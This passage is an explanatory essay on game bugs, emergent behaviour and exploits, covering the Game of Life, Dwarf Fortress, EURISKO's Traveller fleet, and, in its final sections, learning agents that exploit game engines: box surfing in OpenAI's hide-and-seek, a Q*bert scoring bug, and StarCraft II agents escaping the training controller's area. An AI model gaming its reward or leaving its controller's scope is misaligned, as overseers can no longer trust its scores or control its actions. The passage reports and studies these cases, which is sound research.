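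But money may not be the whole explanation. Fans complained that the rocket glitch broke the game, and Backus adds that it went against what players expected and what the developers intended. The materials glitch was more ambiguous.

The sceptic is right that the verdict can change while the code stays the same, but the verdict doesn't affect how the code works. If Frontier had liked the hybrid weapons and kept them, the pointer would still have led to the wrong data. Rocket jumping works because explosions push the player, both in Quake, where nobody had planned it, and in Team Fortress 2, where the designers count on it. Investigators can establish this by reading the code and running the game, without asking what anybody wanted.

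The designers' intentions at a given time are also a matter of fact, though they are often harder to establish. Funamizu's decision to keep the combos did not change the fact that his team had not planned them.

People other than the designers also have standards for how a game should behave. If the makers of EVE Online had declared the boot.ini patch a feature, thousands of computers would still have failed to start, and their owners would have had good reason to avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Buda and Primiero under which users, sellers, policy makers and developers would all help determine what counts as correct.

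A studio's decision to remove a behaviour does not by itself show that the behaviour was a bug, because studios also remove things that work as designed, as Frontier did with the NPCs' engineered weapons in Elite Dangerous.

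## What counts as emergent behaviour

Players and journalists usually use "emergent" loosely, for any outcome produced by simpler rules interacting. Philosophers, artificial life researchers and game scholars have tried to define the term more precisely, but their definitions conflict even for very simple systems.

The usual test case is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It has no players and runs on a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

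In Conway's Game of Life, a horizontal row of three live cells becomes vertical after one step and horizontal again after the next. The middle cell survives because it has two live neighbours, while the end cells die because they have only one each. The dead cells directly above and below the middle come alive because they each have three. Another pattern, the glider, has five live cells. After four steps, the same shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal, so it seems to move across the grid, although every cell stays in place and the rules include nothing about movement.

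### Behaviour that only a simulation reveals

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gives the most influential exact definition. It applies to a system made of parts and a rule for how the parts change, called the microdynamic. A large-scale state of the system, or macrostate, is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the microdynamic and the external conditions, but only by simulation.

Simulating a system means applying its rule step by step and seeing what happens. The only external condition in the Game of Life is the starting pattern, while those in a video game would also include every button the players press.

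The row of three cells is not weakly emergent, because its later states can be predicted without running the steps in between. It will be horizontal again after a million steps, because a million is an even number. Similarly, a glider on an empty grid will have moved 1,000 cells along its diagonal after 4,000 steps.

The R pentomino also starts with five live cells, but it soon throws off gliders and debris in all directions. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it. It settles after 1,103 steps, and the cells that stay in place fit into a region of 51 by 109 cells. The limit on its growth is Bedau's main example of weak emergence.

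Somewhat surprisingly, the glider, many people's favourite example of emergence, fits Bedau's definition poorly. He accepts that nobody needs a simulation to see that a pattern consisting of one glider contains a glider. But finding out whether a random pattern will soon produce one usually does require a simulation. Of the two random patterns he shows, one was producing a glider by step 26 and the other had produced none by step 115.

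People can still find regularities in such a system by running it many times. Bedau suggests estimating the probability that a random pattern quickly produces a glider. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found that simple large-scale models of the Game of Life made good predictions once fitted to simulation data, while a model built from the rules for single cells failed. A game studio is often in the same position. It may know from thousands of simulated battles that one fleet usually beats another, without being able to derive this from the rules.

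Bedau's definition can be criticised for covering almost any complex program, and he mostly accepts this. He grants that even a knife's ability to slice bread might be weakly emergent relative to its molecules, and he calls weak emergence "the rule rather than the exception". Researchers therefore have to pick out the cases worth studying.

In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain instead narrows the definition. She argues that the macrostates must also be algorithmically compressible, which roughly means that a short description can replace a long list of details. For example, a pattern called a glider gun releases a glider at regular intervals, so one sentence can describe all its future output. A heap of debris may have no description much shorter than a list of its cells. Berenstain's definition is closer to ordinary usage, since people rarely call such debris emergent.

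Another objection is that "emergent" may only mean "not yet understood". Bedau replies that his definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Even someone who could calculate perfectly would have to work through the steps, though she would do it much faster.

This makes the definition objective, but we can't always be certain whether a behaviour meets it. Bedau knows of no proof that the R pentomino has no shortcut, and his evidence is that nobody has found one. Conway proved that patterns in the Game of Life can form a universal computer, one that can run any algorithm. No single procedure can therefore determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will settle down. But the R pentomino in particular could still have a shortcut, and finding it would show that Bedau's example was not weakly emergent.

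The hybrid weapons in Elite Dangerous were surprising, but their firing was not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because anyone who knows about the wrong pointer can work out how a hybrid will fire without running the game. It is harder to work out whether a particular session would produce a hybrid, because that depended on the exact order of events on several players' machines.

### Design, observation and surprise

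Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, took a less formal approach. Their field builds simulated creatures and watches what they do, and they thought their colleagues used the word "emergence" too freely. They modelled their test on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which relies on a human judge instead of a definition. It has three conditions:

1. Design: the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components, in one language.
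2. Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes the system's global behaviour over time, in another language.
3. Surprise: the two languages are different, and the link between the local interactions and the global behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

In the Game of Life, the design language describes cells and their neighbours, while the observation language describes gliders and guns. Whether the third condition, surprise, is met depends on the observer.

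Ronald and colleagues judged several cases, including Langton's ant, which moves one cell at a time over a black and white grid. If it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left, and if it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. Eventually it starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends forever in one direction. They called this emergent, but not the behaviour of a robot that followed walls. One part of the robot's program sought walls and another avoided obstacles, so anyone who knew about both parts could easily have predicted the result.

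Ronald and colleagues' third case was a flock of simulated birds. Each bird avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their average heading and steers towards their average position. The flock can then part around an obstacle and join up again. The researchers thought this behaviour was clearly emergent when it was first reported in 1987, but conceded that it might no longer be, because the technique had become so common in computer graphics.

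In *Engineering Emergence*, Stepney, Polack and Turner think a scientific property can't depend on an observer's ignorance. If it did, gliders would be emergent only the first time someone saw them, and not even then if that person had already heard of them. They therefore drop surprise from the definition but keep the two languages. A property is emergent if the higher-level language needs concepts that the lower-level language doesn't have, so gliders are emergent however many times people have seen them.

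But this version is very broad too. Stepney and colleagues count a computer's memory as emergent from its logic gates, and any program's execution as emergent from the flow of electrons. If every running program is emergent, calling an NPC's behaviour emergent isn't very informative.

Ronald and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. Because people are easily surprised, the researchers cared less about the observer's initial surprise than about how hard it was for the observer to connect the two descriptions afterwards. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) illustrates this with an imaginary litter-collecting office robot. Its engineer produces it by simulated evolution and can report that it collects 72 per cent of the litter, but can't fully explain how. The engineer is surprised every time they think hard about the robot, even though it works.

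Lasting surprise is a better criterion than momentary surprise because other people can check whether anyone has an explanation. But it still depends on what people understand, so if someone explained the robot's behaviour tomorrow, that behaviour would no longer pass the test, even though the robot had not changed. The worry that "emergent" means "not yet understood" is therefore much more serious for this test than for Bedau's definition.

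Ronald and colleagues recognised that the label "emergent" could replace an explanation. They point out that when a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, the programmer starts debugging, but when a society of simulated agents does, researchers may announce emergent behaviour without looking for the cause. Much of the press did the same with the Elite Dangerous NPCs. One precaution Ronald and colleagues discuss is writing down what the observer expects before the system runs. This record shows whether the observer was really surprised, but not what caused the behaviour.

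### Emergence as an aim of game design

Game designers often want emergence. Soler-Adillon, in *The Open, the Closed and the Emergent*, describes an influential distinction that the game scholar Jesper Juul drew in 2002 between games of emergence and games of progression. A game of emergence has a fairly small set of rules that can lead to many different outcomes, as in card games, most board games and strategy games. In a game of progression, such as a classic adventure game, the player performs a series of tasks that the designer set in advance.

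Juul also offered a rule of thumb for telling games of progression from games of emergence, based on the guides that players write. Games of progression have walkthroughs that list what to do in order, while games of emergence have strategy guides with general advice, because nobody can list the right moves in advance. Most video games fall somewhere in between.

Juul describes emergent situations and strategies as ones that the designer did not anticipate and that nobody can easily derive from the rules. A strategy can meet the first condition but not the second. In Deus Ex (2000), players surprised the designers by attaching mines to walls and climbing them like a ladder. Once someone thinks of the trick, it is easy to derive without a simulation, because the mines stick to walls and a character can stand on them.

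Soler-Adillon objects that Juul's category confuses emergence with openness. A four-digit bicycle lock has 10,000 settings, but nothing emerges from it. Soler-Adillon reserves the word for self-organisation, where local interactions produce a pattern that none of the parts intends, and novelty, where a system shows functions or behaviours that nobody expected. By this standard, a game can offer the player many choices without any emergence.

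The Game of Life fits Juul's distinction awkwardly, because it has no player and no goal, but it shows that people can plan emergent behaviour. Wolfram, in *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation from Half a Century*, describes the long effort to build structures in the Game of Life that work as clocks, wires and logic gates. The rules are defined only in terms of cells and their neighbours, so the behaviour of a logic gate built from glider guns is emergent in Stepney and colleagues' sense, even though the builder wanted and expected it.

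### The drunk cats of Dwarf Fortress

Emergent behaviour can also be a bug. *Amorphous Fortress* (Charity, Rajesh and colleagues, 2023) includes "accidental cat poisonings in Dwarf Fortress" among its examples of unintentional, emergent behaviour in games. Dwarf Fortress simulates a settlement of dwarves in great detail. After a 2015 update added taverns, players began to find dead cats.

According to Tarn Adams, the game's programmer, dwarves in the taverns spilled their drinks, and cats walked through the puddles. Years earlier, Adams had written code to let creatures track blood on their feet, and it worked for any liquid, so the cats now had alcohol on their paws. Cats in the game lick themselves clean, and they swallow whatever they lick off. The game then calculated how drunk each cat was from the amount it had swallowed and its body size.

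All of these rules made sense, and Adams had written them on purpose. The mistake was in the amount of alcohol. He hadn't been thinking about drunkenness when he wrote the code for licking, and the game treated the alcohol from a cat's paws as a full dose, which for a drink meant a mug. If a dwarf is 12 times the size of a cat, and the effect of alcohol depends on the amount relative to body size, one mug will affect the cat as much as 12 mugs affect the dwarf.

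The deaths were a bug, since Adams had not meant a cat to swallow a whole mug of beer by washing its paws. They were also emergent in the loose sense, because no single rule made taverns kill cats, and the deaths required spilling, walking, licking and drunkenness to interact. Correcting the amount swallowed would fix the bug and let the cats survive. The interaction would remain, because cats would still pick up alcohol in taverns and swallow it when they washed.

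The deaths are harder to classify under the stricter definitions. Once Adams had traced the chain of rules, he could explain the deaths in a few sentences, so the general effect doesn't seem to be weakly emergent. Predicting whether a particular cat will die next month, however, probably does require a simulation. The surprise also faded once people knew the explanation, as it did with the flocking birds. Whether the deaths count as emergent does not determine whether they were a bug.

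The same problem occurs in ordinary computer systems. In 2006 the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul wrote about "emergent misbehaviour", in which a large system behaves badly even though its components may each work as their designers intended. Thrashing is a standard example. Suppose a computer has 10 gigabytes of memory and each program on it constantly uses 3. Any one program would work normally if tested alone, and three run together without trouble, but four need 12 gigabytes, so the computer keeps moving data out to the disk to make room. Each program soon needs the data that was just moved, so the computer spends most of its time moving data back and forth.

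Ronald and Sipper describe a similar risk with software that spreads work across a group of web servers. Even if the programmers implement it perfectly and it works well in normal use, its performance may collapse when the servers are overloaded. Ronald and Sipper therefore recommend especially rigorous testing for products that rely on emergent behaviour, and they do not treat "emergent" as an excuse for the failure or as praise for the software.

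### Emergence and selection

The cats were following a script for washing, not trying to get drunk, and swallowing alcohol at the tavern did not make a cat more likely to return. In other systems, emergent behaviour arises partly because selection favours its effects.

Bedau's second example is a model by Norman Packard, in which simulated agents search a grid for resources. Agents that find enough survive and reproduce, and their genes determine how they respond to their surroundings. In a later version, each agent also has a gene for its own mutation rate, which affects how much its offspring differ from it. The population loses good strategies if the rate is too high and rarely finds new ones if it is too low.

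In a typical run, the mutation rate fell until most agents had rates between about 0.001 and 0.01, although nobody had programmed a target for it. The population also became better at gathering resources. In another run, the researchers scrambled all the genes for behaviour at step 333,333, so every agent lost what its ancestors had learned. The average mutation rate rose sharply while the population found new strategies, then fell again.

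The researchers also ran controls in which the mutation rate genes drifted at random. The rates in those runs showed no consistent direction, which is good evidence that natural selection caused the fall in the others. The fall was both selected and emergent, in Bedau's sense and in the loose one. The same is true of some behaviour that game agents learn, such as box surfing, in which simulated players ride around on top of boxes.

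"Emergent" therefore describes how a behaviour arises, whether or not the designers wanted it or the agent aimed at it. The builder of a logic gate in the Game of Life wants the behaviour that emerges, while Adams did not want the cats to die. Machine learning researchers use the word in another sense when they describe the "emergent abilities" of large language models, which are skills that appear in larger models but not in smaller ones.

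## Unforeseen designs that break no rule

The agents in Packard's model acquired good strategies because successful agents had more offspring. A program can design equipment in a similar way, and the result can surprise people even when the software works correctly and the design obeys the rules. In the best-known example, from 1981, a program called EURISKO helped design a fleet of imaginary spaceships that won a national wargame tournament.

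Douglas Lenat of Stanford University wrote the program EURISKO to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb, in several fields. His paper *EURISKO* describes how he applied it to Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament based on the science-fiction game Traveller. The players applied the printed rules themselves, so the tournament had no code that could contain a bug. Lenat's simulation of the game could have had bugs, but the tournament would not have allowed a ship that was legal only in the simulation.

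### A trillion credits to spend

Each player had a trillion credits, the game's currency, to spend on a fleet. More than a hundred pages of rules set out the costs and trade-offs. A player first designed individual ships, choosing their weapons, armour, fuel, agility and backup systems. Thicker armour protected a ship better, but it cost more, weighed more and made the ship less agile.

The player then combined the ships into a fleet, which had to meet further conditions. The 1981 conditions, quoted by a Traveller player in Pete's forum thread *Eurisko and TCS*, required every ship to be able to accelerate at 1 g and the squadron to be able to travel a certain distance between stars and refuel from gas giants.

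Lenat counts about 50 parameters per ship, with around 10 values each, which makes 10⁵⁰ possible ships. A fleet could contain up to 100 different ships, so there were up to 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible fleets, including illegal ones. Battles took little tactical skill, and the winner depended mostly on the design of the two fleets. The game's designers were convinced by their own computer analysis that the best fleet had about 20 enormous ships, and most entrants brought something similar.

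### How the program searched

Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, including armour, agility and each type of weapon. He also gave EURISKO a conventional starting fleet of twenty large, fairly fast ships, each with one huge gun. The program changed this fleet, for example by altering the number of ships or their weapons, and discarded any version that broke the rules. It then simulated a battle between two fleets, which took 2 to 30 minutes. It ran some 10,000 battles before the first tournament, as Johnson reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984).

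The changes were random at first. After each battle, EURISKO compared the two fleets and proposed several general rules that would favour the winner, such as "more armour is better". It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one remained, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and violated the others, and simulated battles between them. The rules that did best guided later changes.

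The program also gave each concept a worth between 0 and 1,000. Energy guns started at 500 and fell to 100, because ships could carry enough armour to be immune to them. EURISKO concluded instead from their failure that a weapon that can't hit anything at long range probably isn't worth buying in large numbers. Lenat thought this was good advice, although range had not been the main problem.

One of its most useful heuristics was to choose nearly extreme values. For example, the main warships had an agility of 2, just above the minimum, and the fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100.

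EURISKO made some discoveries by accident. In one simulated battle, the only survivor on the losing side was a tiny, unarmed and very agile "lifeboat", which the enemy could not hit round after round. EURISKO made it a rule to include such a ship. It then searched for something that could destroy one, in case an opponent included one too, and eventually found a slow, unarmoured ship with the largest possible guidance computer and a single enormous weapon. Players usually ignored this weapon because it was useless against armour, but it was very easy to aim.

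### Why 96 weak ships beat 20 strong ones

In *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, collins355 reproduces a listing that includes 75 identical ships for the main battle line. They were slow and heavily armoured, and carried many small missile weapons instead of one big gun.

Each of these ships was much weaker than an enemy ship. In a typical first exchange of fire, EURISKO lost 15 ships, less than a sixth of its fleet, while the enemy lost 5 of about 20, a quarter of its fleet. After the second exchange, EURISKO led by 70 ships to 11, and after the fourth by 46 to 1.

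Pete attributes the result partly to Lanchester's law, a simple mathematical model of combat. In its best-known form, a side's strength is the effectiveness of each ship multiplied by the square of the number of ships. A larger fleet fires more shots and takes longer to destroy, so it also fires for longer. In the first exchange, each enemy ship sank 0.75 ships and each of EURISKO's sank about 0.05, so the enemy ships were about 14 times as effective. But EURISKO had 4.8 times as many ships, and 4.8² is about 23, so its fleet was stronger overall.

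Other advantages came from details of the rules. Most of the main warships carried a single laser, which was useless as a weapon but absorbed damage because of the way the rules distributed hits. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 people aboard, still enough to run the ship. The battle-line ships in the published listing have crews of 131, so this trick presumably belonged to another design.

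Lenat gives more examples in a companion paper, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983). The rules required each fleet to hold back a certain tonnage of ships as fuel tenders. Lenat's fleet used warships for this, and they changed places with damaged ships at the front. The rules explicitly allowed the swap, but players had only used it in desperation, near the end of a battle. The program also found that fighters could carry just enough equipment to reach the battle and then jettison it, so they didn't need a carrier.

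The fleet won all six rounds. Its second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. In the final, Lenat met a fleet that also had heavy armour and few large weapons, but no fast ships and nothing that could hit one. He pointed out that if he began to lose, he could leave only the lifeboat in the front line, repair everything else behind it, and effectively restart the battle as often as necessary until he was winning. The opponent did the calculations and surrendered.

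### New rules and a new fleet

For 1982, the organisers banned repairs during a battle, which made the lifeboat almost worthless. They also banned the self-transporting fighters and stopped ships from changing places instantly. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules only appeared a week or so before the tournament, which would have been too late for him in the first year. But many of EURISKO's general heuristics still worked, including the preference for nearly extreme values.

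The 1982 fleet was in some ways the opposite of its predecessor. Most of its ships were very fast and had no armour. One type had enormous firepower and practically no defence, and it led the opponent in the final to resign before the shooting started. The new rules had also created opportunities. When damage slowed one kind of ship, it sank itself to avoid reducing the whole fleet's agility. One player in Pete's thread says that the published rules contain nothing about scuttling ships, so he thinks a referee must have allowed it.

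Lenat won again. When he wrote his account of the program, he was still looking forward to the 1983 tournament, for which the organisers planned to ban drop tanks (fuel tanks that a ship can jettison). He later told Johnson that he stayed away because the organisers had threatened to discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

### How much was Lenat's work

Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 per cent. He left the program running overnight, and in the morning he read the results, removed heuristics he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. He did this after roughly every 12 hours of machine time, or around a hundred times over the program's total of about 1,300 hours. He says the program produced all the innovative designs, but that neither of them could have won alone.

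It is hard to tell whether some of the ideas came from EURISKO or from Lenat. Lenat says EURISKO found the self-transporting fighters more or less by accident and did not properly appreciate them. For the fuel tenders, he writes that a heuristic "caused us to consider" using warships, which doesn't make clear whether he or the program had the idea. One player in Pete's thread interprets another of Lenat's articles to mean that the drop tanks were Lenat's idea.

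Lenat's reputation gave people another reason to be careful about EURISKO. His previous program, AM, had caused a sensation because it seemed to make mathematical discoveries on its own. But Haase writes in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that the automated super-mathematicians it seemed to promise never appeared. For decades outsiders could not examine EURISKO, because Lenat did not release the code and later said he had kept no copy.

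In November 2023, after Lenat's death, people searching an archive of old Stanford files found EURISKO and some files related to Traveller, as White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. The code now runs again, and seveno4's *EURISKO* repository has instructions for running it. But repeating the Traveller result would require reproducing Lenat's morning decisions as well as the program's search.

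EURISKO's heuristics may have mattered less than the simulator. Someone who can try thousands of battles in a few weeks has a large advantage over people who play by hand, even with a crude search method. A human player also came second in 1981 with a similar, less extreme fleet, so a person could find the basic idea without EURISKO. These doubts affect how much credit the program deserves, not whether the fleet was legal or whether the game's designers had expected it.

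### A strategy or a loophole?

The rules as written permit every design loophole, so defenders of the fleet need to show more than that it followed the rules.

Lenat calls the discoveries "loopholes" and writes that they mostly concerned the fine structure of the Traveller rules and probably had little application to real naval design. The organisers' response supports this view, since they banned several of the tactics as soon as they saw them. One critic in Pete's thread thinks the referees should never have admitted the 1981 fleet, because its use of drop tanks violated the spirit of the contest even if it followed the rules.

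Another player in the thread replies that realism is a strange standard for a game with an infinite supply of missiles. If organisers can reject a fleet for being unrealistic without having required realism in advance, they can reject almost any clever idea. On this view, Lenat achieved the aim of the tournament, which was to find the best fleet under the published rules.

The two sides partly disagree about what the rules were for. If the rules were meant to simulate a war, a ship that benefits from having 101 people instead of 99 is exploiting a flaw in the simulation, but if they were only meant to define a contest, adding the two people is good play. The organisers probably wanted the rules to do some of both.

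It helps to judge the parts of the fleet separately. The rule about crew losses was meant to make crew hits weaken a ship, but the 101-person crew kept the first hit from doing so. If each hit had removed half the crew, the two extra people would have been almost useless. The lifeboat is also fairly clearly a loophole, because it turned a rule that let damaged ships recover into a way to restart a lost battle. Pete, who otherwise defends the fleet, considers this tactic "way over the line".

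The large number of cheap ships looks more like a strategy. It worked mainly by spreading the budget over many targets, and it did not require any rule to fail at its purpose. The organisers made large weapons much cheaper in 1982, which suggests that they wanted to make the conventional fleet more competitive and did not object to small weapons as such. But the 1981 ships also benefited from the lasers that absorbed damage, so the design combined the strategy with the loopholes.

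AlphaGo's fifth-line move against Lee Sedol, which Dharna and colleagues call "Move 37", is a much simpler case of surprising but legal play, because Go players adopted the idea without changing the rules.

### Agents in Factorio and other building games

Language models now play games that involve more construction than Traveller did. One is Factorio, in which players extract raw materials and build automated factories to process them. Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025), in *Factorio Learning Environment*, tested models in two settings. The first has 24 structured tasks with fixed resources. In the second, the agent has to build the largest factory it can on an automatically generated map.

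The models of early 2025 showed promising skills over short periods but struggled with spatial reasoning and with analysing their own errors. In the open setting, they discovered ways to speed up growth, such as electric drilling, but failed at more complex production, such as making electronic circuits. Electric drills are a standard part of Factorio, so an agent that starts using them has found an improvement that the designers put there. EURISKO's discovery was of a different kind, because it contradicted what the designers of its game had concluded about the best fleet.

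Scores alone would often fail to reveal an unforeseen design. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ORAK*, tested 15 language models on tasks from 12 commercial games. In their Minecraft task, the agent writes code to control a character that has to craft a particular item, and it is scored on whether the item ends up in the character's inventory. An agent that obtained the item in a new way would get the same score as one that followed the usual recipe. In the farming game Stardew Valley, the score is profit over the first 13 days, so an unusual farm would show up only as a higher or lower number.

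BesiegeField, a machine-design testbed based on the building game Besiege, is closer to Lenat's problem because the agent has to design the machine itself. But a strange machine would not be enough to establish an unforeseen strategy there either. Somebody would have to check that it obeyed the rules and find out what the designers and experienced players had expected. For EURISKO, we have a published fleet, a rulebook, and a record that the designers believed in 20 large ships. A language model's training text may also have included a description of the design. EURISKO had no such source, and nobody connected with the program had played the game before the first tournament.

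### Accidents that a program keeps

EURISKO's fleet and the hybrid weapons in Elite Dangerous both gave players enemies that nobody had planned, and both arose partly by accident. However, when a lifeboat survived by chance, EURISKO recorded the fact, put lifeboats in later fleets and looked for a counter to them, while nothing in Elite Dangerous did the same for a hybrid railgun.

When the Traveller organisers removed several of EURISKO's best tricks, the program searched under the new rules until it found a different winning fleet. But after Frontier's patch, the NPCs could not search for a replacement for their hybrids.

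## Agents that learn to use faults in the game engine

EURISKO kept the lifeboat in its fleets because one had survived a battle by accident. A learning agent can similarly come across a fault in the game's software by accident, and training can lead it to use that fault in game after game.

### How training selects an exploit

An agent usually first triggers a fault by chance. Learning agents act partly at random, because an agent that only repeated its best known action would never find a better one. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) describes a common scheme in which agents begin training by choosing every action at random. The share of random actions then falls steadily to 5 per cent over the first 50,000 time steps and stays there.

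Suppose a fault requires three particular actions in a row, and the agent has ten actions to choose from. An agent that acts at random will perform the sequence about once in 1,000 attempts. Later, when only 5 per cent of its choices are random and it otherwise prefers other actions, each of the three actions has a probability of 0.5 per cent, so the sequence comes up about once in 8 million attempts. Research agents often play many millions of games, so even a sequence this rare can occur.

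The fault must also increase the agent's reward. If it does, training makes the actions that trigger it more frequent, as it would any other rewarded behaviour. The agent does not need to identify the fault for this to happen. A point scored through a fault has the same value as one scored through good play, and nothing else in the agent's input distinguishes them.

Some faults earn no reward, so training gives an agent no reason to return to them. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes a bug that sometimes stopped a game of BattleZone from ending. The bug was in the emulator, the program that imitates an old Atari console. More than 20 hours of random actions earned no reward and did not end the game. An agent could reach this state by chance and waste training time in it, so the researchers recommend ending any game after five minutes without reward.

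### Hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps

The best-known exploits of this kind come from an OpenAI experiment described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019). The researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena whose physics was meant to be realistic.

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The arena contains randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine boxes, and two ramps. An agent can move by applying a force to itself, grab a nearby object in front of it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents can see objects and other agents only within a 135-degree cone in front of them, and only if nothing blocks their view.

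A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody receives any reward, so the hiders have time to prepare. In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders get +1 if the seekers can't see any of them and −1 otherwise. The seekers get the opposite. Any agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square gets a penalty of 10. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp, so they will only learn to use one if it helps them hide or seek.

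The agents learned by self-play, and their strategies changed in six phases. At first, the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to move boxes together or against walls, lock them, and hide inside the resulting forts. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to a fort, climb it and jump in. Within 10 million games, the hiders countered this by using the preparation time to move the ramps to the edge of the arena, far from the fort, and lock them there.

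Baker and colleagues thought this fourth phase would be the last. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, none of the strategies until then had surprised them. But after about 380 million games in total, the seekers began to "surf". A seeker dragged a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box, and rode it to the hiders' fort. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine, "We were not expecting that to happen, but it was exciting when it did."

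In the sixth phase, which began after 458 million games according to Quanta, the hiders learned to lock every spare box before building their fort. Their reward still kept falling, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

The seekers learned to surf some 270 million games after the hiders had learned to lock up the ramps. This delay makes sense because a seeker has little reason to ride a box while the hiders are standing in the open, or while it can still drag a ramp to their fort. Surfing also takes several steps, and a seeker that performs only the first few gains nothing from moving the box.

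The later phases also depended on variety in the arena. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, used one agent per side, and put the same seven boxes in the same places every time, training never got past the second phase, so they would not have discovered surfing from that arena alone.

### How the exploits worked and what OpenAI did about them

Surfing was one of several unintended ways the agents used the arena. In the earliest versions, the arena had no edge. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards with it forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The hiders had a head start, so they always won. The seekers had little to learn from, because they lost whatever they did.

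The physics worked properly in this case, since a movable wall should block the view and an endless plain should give agents room to run. The designers had not limited how far the agents could go, because people playing hide-and-seek don't normally run away from the playing area. OpenAI added walls around the arena and a penalty for going too far outside it.

Box surfing was possible because the simulated agents had no legs, and their movement action applied a force directly to their bodies, whether or not they were touching the ground. If an agent grabbed the box underneath it and then applied this force, the box moved with it. A person standing on a box can't move it by pulling on it, because their feet push the box backwards as hard as their hands pull it forwards.

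Baker and colleagues did not change the movement action, although applying the force only to agents on the ground would presumably have stopped the surfing. Locking the boxes became the hiders' main defence. OpenAI later wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies the agents found.

The hiders also learned to remove the ramps from the arena. If a hider pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, the ramp passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it. Physics simulators usually calculate movement in small time steps and push solid objects apart if they overlap. In a corner, this correction can push an object out on the wrong side, which is probably what happened here.

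For the hiders, moving a ramp outside the wall was about as good as locking it at the edge, because both kept the seekers out of the fort and the reward depended only on that. Only moving it outside required a physics failure. In a simpler version of the arena, Baker and colleagues penalised both teams for taking objects outside. Such a penalty discourages the trick, but the ramp can still pass through the wall.

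Seekers could also exploit ramps to launch themselves upwards, by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Baker and colleagues describe their agents as "very skilled at exploiting small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", and suggest future research into building environments without such unwanted behaviour.

If a strategy is valuable enough, penalties may only delay it. In another version of the game, the hiders had to protect 50 pellets of food, and the team hoped they would build a large fort around the food. Instead, without using any fault in the physics, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when the seekers couldn't move, and trapped them there with boxes.

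Baker and colleagues also tried different penalties for hiders that went too close to the walls. The trapping strategy appeared after about 35 billion samples of play with no penalty, about 70 billion when the penalty applied only after the preparation phase, and about 140 billion when it applied throughout the game. In that last case, the hiders learned to stay near the middle and push the seekers towards the corner with a long box.

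### Q*bert, StarCraft II and Doom

Three other well-known exploits date from 2018 and 2019. Like the hide-and-seek agents, the agents that found them were small neural networks that learned a single game, with no language training and no information about how people play.

In the arcade game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train agents to play it. This method varies and selects whole policies instead of single actions. In each round, their program made 798 slightly altered copies of the current network, had each copy play a game, and ranked the copies by score. The next network was a weighted average of the best 50. Their formula gave the top copy about 8 per cent of the weight and the fiftieth 0.02 per cent.

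Because only the ranking mattered, a copy that came first with a million points had no more influence than one that came first by ten points. A single freak score could therefore change the policy only a little, and an exploit had to produce high scores over many rounds to become established.

In one training run, the agent found such an exploit. It completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million points. The final agents from the other two runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points.

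Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this a bug but say they don't know what caused it, so they were judging by its symptoms, as players usually have to. The exploit was also unreliable. The same network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in how they started. It had evidently learned movements that triggered the bug from some starting conditions, but not how to trigger it from the others.

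Another Q*bert agent found an exploit that seems to involve no bug. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life but gained enough points to earn a new one, so it could keep repeating this. If the designers wanted players to climb through the levels, this was a loophole in the scoring rules.

The StarCraft II exploit involved two programs that were both meant to control the same units. In the benchmark built by Samvelyan and colleagues, two small armies fight. A separate learning agent controls each unit in one army, and the game's built-in scripted AI controls the other army.

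Jakob Foerster, who worked on the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that reward rose during the first experiments, so the team assumed the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the games, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. Control then returned to the built-in AI, which was quite good at fighting and won battles for them.

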